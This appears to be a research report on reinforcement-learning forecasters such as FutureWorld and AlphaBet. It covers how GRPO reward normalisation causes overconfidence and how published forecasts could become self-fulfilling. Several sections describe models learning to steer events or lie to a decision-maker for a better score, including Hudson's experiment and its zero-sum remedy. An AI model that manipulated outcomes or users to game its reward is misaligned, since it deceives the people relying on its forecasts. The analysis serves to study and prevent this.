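Publishing a forecast would affect some outcomes much more than others. It would not change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but *FutureWorld*'s benchmark also includes questions about which words Google will use on its next earnings call. Similarly, the 14-billion-parameter model had to predict whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A speaker who saw such a forecast could easily make it come true or prove it wrong. A one-day deadline leaves enough time for that, though it may be too short for a forecast to affect an election.

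*FutureWorld* also discards questions whose outcomes it can't retrieve on time, sometimes because the event was postponed or cancelled. Over five days, it discarded an average of about 36% of questions. If the system published its forecasts, an alarming one might persuade organisers to postpone an event. The question would then be dropped from training, so the training data wouldn't show the forecast's influence.

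Other people's forecasts can still affect what these models learn. *FutureWorld* lets its models read prediction markets while they search. Suppose a bank's failure is rated likely on a widely read market, depositors panic, and the bank fails. A model that copied the market's number would earn a good score, even though nobody had read the model's own forecast. It could learn to repeat influential forecasts without distinguishing them from well-informed ones. If people later read the model's forecasts too, those forecasts would add to the influence of whatever source the model had copied.

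### What do the KL settings tell us?

A beta of 0.005 would barely restrain steering in the bank example. Even with a frozen reference policy, a reward gap of 0.12 would, at the optimum, multiply the odds of steering by e²⁴, or about 26 billion (this report's calculation). In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, each outer round of training also resets the reference policy to the current policy, which weakens the penalty further. The paper gives 0.005 as the initial value and mentions a schedule, but doesn't give later values or the number of resets.

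Even with the KL penalty, the model trained with modified GRPO sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote broken phrases when there were no other safeguards. For the larger runs, the researchers added separate penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations. These reduced the problems but didn't remove them.

The same scoring system could add a reward for good explanations. If the grader gave persuasive explanations higher scores regardless of their quality, the system would reward persuasiveness even on historical questions. The researchers didn't report testing for this.

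*AlphaBet* includes one comparison system trained with a penalty for diverging from a frozen model. This system reproduces an earlier method, OpenForecaster, on GLM-4.5-Air, using 52,183 generated questions and a beta of 0.005. The trained model's Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on one benchmark (0.765 against 0.731) and better on the other (0.583 against 0.612). These scores are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the run also differed from the main *AlphaBet* runs in its questions, evidence and learning rate. None of these studies varied beta alone, so they can't show how a KL penalty affects a forecaster's habits.

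### Why forecasts drifted toward 0 and 1

Standard GRPO made the 14-billion-parameter model overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On the question about Trump and Ukraine, it reasoned that 20 mentions were very unlikely and then answered 0.000. With modified GRPO, which differed only in not dividing by the spread of rewards, 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges. For a model trained on the larger question set with the added safeguards, the share was 13.1%.

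A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group are 0.2 and half are 0.05. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.05 scores better by 0.0375. If it does happen, the forecast of 0.05 scores worse by 0.2625. On average, the honest forecast of 0.2 scores better by 0.0225, because the forecast of 0.05 loses much more when the event happens than it gains when it doesn't.

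Dividing by the spread gives the better forecast in each group an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so the rare large loss counts no more than the common small gain. The forecast of 0.05 is better 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training reinforces this overconfident forecast (this report's calculation).

*AlphaBet* extends an earlier analysis of yes-or-no questions to questions with any number of outcomes. Let q_k be the probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ_k the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's forecasts when outcome k happens. For large groups, and ignoring a small constant, standard GRPO pushes the model toward probabilities proportional to

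q_k / σ_k.

Dividing rewards by their spread within the group keeps the honest answer as the target only if that spread is the same for every outcome. Subtracting the group's average without dividing leaves the honest answer as the target.

For a yes-or-no question, if the forecasts are clustered closely around p, the spread of their Brier rewards is proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't. GRPO then pushes the model toward the true odds multiplied by its current odds. If the true probability is 20% and the model answers 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, it is pushed toward odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. As its forecasts fall, the target falls further. A correct answer of 80% is pushed toward 94%, and there is no push only when the correct answer is 50% (this report's calculation).

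*AlphaBet* tested this by training matched models with and without the division. After 39 training steps, the model trained with it had a worse Brier score, 0.763 against 0.673. Some of the gap came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 of these out of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it. But the division also made scores significantly worse among the forecasts where both models gave valid answers. It had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right, so the damage was mostly to the probabilities. The distortion sharpened forecasts in these runs, though in theory it can also flatten them.

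### Overconfidence can look like steering

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 39% of forecasts were near 0 or 1 after training. Influence can't have caused this drift toward extremes, because the questions had already resolved. A model that learned to steer events would also tend to give extreme probabilities, since the Brier score rewards making events more certain. A developer who saw the same drift after training on published forecasts might therefore reasonably suspect manipulation.

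Unlike steering, overconfidence makes the score worse. An overconfident model should also make extreme forecasts about the weather and extreme sealed forecasts, so comparing sealed and published forecasts could help distinguish overconfidence from steering.

Overconfidence can still lead to steering by accident. Suppose a bank has a 55% chance of failing, and any published forecast of 60% or more starts a run that raises the chance to 90%. Standard GRPO would push an honest forecast of 55% upwards, possibly past the 60% threshold, even if the model had trained only on past events. If a developer later trained on published forecasts, the model would already be making many steering forecasts that this training could reinforce. If the bank had a 30% chance of failing, overconfidence would instead push the forecast down, away from the threshold. The effect of overconfidence on the starting probability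 of steering therefore depends on which events people ask about.

### Learning to manipulate, and unlearning it

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Hudson, contains an experiment in which models did learn to manipulate the person who used their predictions. The training calculated how small changes in a prediction would alter that person's decision, and adjusted the model to exploit the effect. A developer is unlikely to do this on purpose with a real forecaster, so Hudson lists four other ways in which steering could arise:

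- A model might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Selection might favour influential forecasters, for example if developers keep the best-scoring of many models, or customers move to the company with the best record.
- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it is deployed and knows that it can influence the outcome.
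- Developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

The third route is the most relevant to the systems trained on historical questions. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts doesn't need any of these routes, because the reward already includes any effect the forecast had on the event.

Hudson studies a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available action and then picks the one with the best predicted result. This gives a forecaster a reason to lie. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes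 the second, whose outcome is more predictable, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

The proposed remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable action then benefits no forecaster, because it raises all their scores equally. The decision-maker also believes the most favourable prediction for each action. If one forecaster lies about the first action and the other is honest, the decision-maker still takes the first action, and the liar scores 0.22 less than the honest one (this report's calculation). If both lie, either one can gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best action and the predictions about it are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum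 rules, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss, can achieve this.

The experiment had eight actions, eight outcomes and a randomly generated neural network that set the true probabilities. Without the remedy, models became very accurate about the actions that were chosen, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem was self-reinforcing, because the worse a model's prediction for an action became, the more the model gained from preventing that action.

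Models trained with zero-sum scoring didn't learn to manipulate. Hudson then applied the same scoring to models that had already learned to do so. Making each model compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to influence the decision. Making it compete against a slightly different version of itself reduced manipulation faster and further, and the decision-maker did better as a result.

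The task was small and artificial, and Hudson doesn't mention using a pretrained language model. The models learned to manipulate because training pushed them to, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining on text about influential forecasts makes a model inclined to manipulate beforehand. It does show that training can remove manipulation that has been measured, when the whole environment is known and simulated.

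Group-relative training resembles Hudson's remedy when all the forecasts in a group share one outcome. In *FutureWorld*, subtracting the average of four rewards leaves each forecast with three quarters of the difference between its own reward and the average of the other three. This is a zero-sum score multiplied by a constant. But Hudson's remedy also requires forecasts of what would happen under each possible response, and *FutureWorld* only covers forecasts of what will happen. Even with zero-sum scoring, a published forecast of 0.9 can therefore gain an advantage by causing a bank run that makes it right and the other three wrong.

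### Which studies measured steering?

Hudson tracked manipulation during training by comparing accuracy on the chosen actions with accuracy on all actions. None of the three language-model studies made an equivalent measurement before or after training. They also didn't test whether their models' rationales became more persuasive.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for much larger training runs and list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call for methods to handle feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes they predict.

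*FutureWorld* saved each model before training and after each of the eight days of training, so a first measurement wouldn't require training another model. Running the sealed-versus-published test on all nine versions of each model would show whether ordinary accuracy training, with no reward for influence, makes a model more or less likely to steer when told that people are reading its forecasts.
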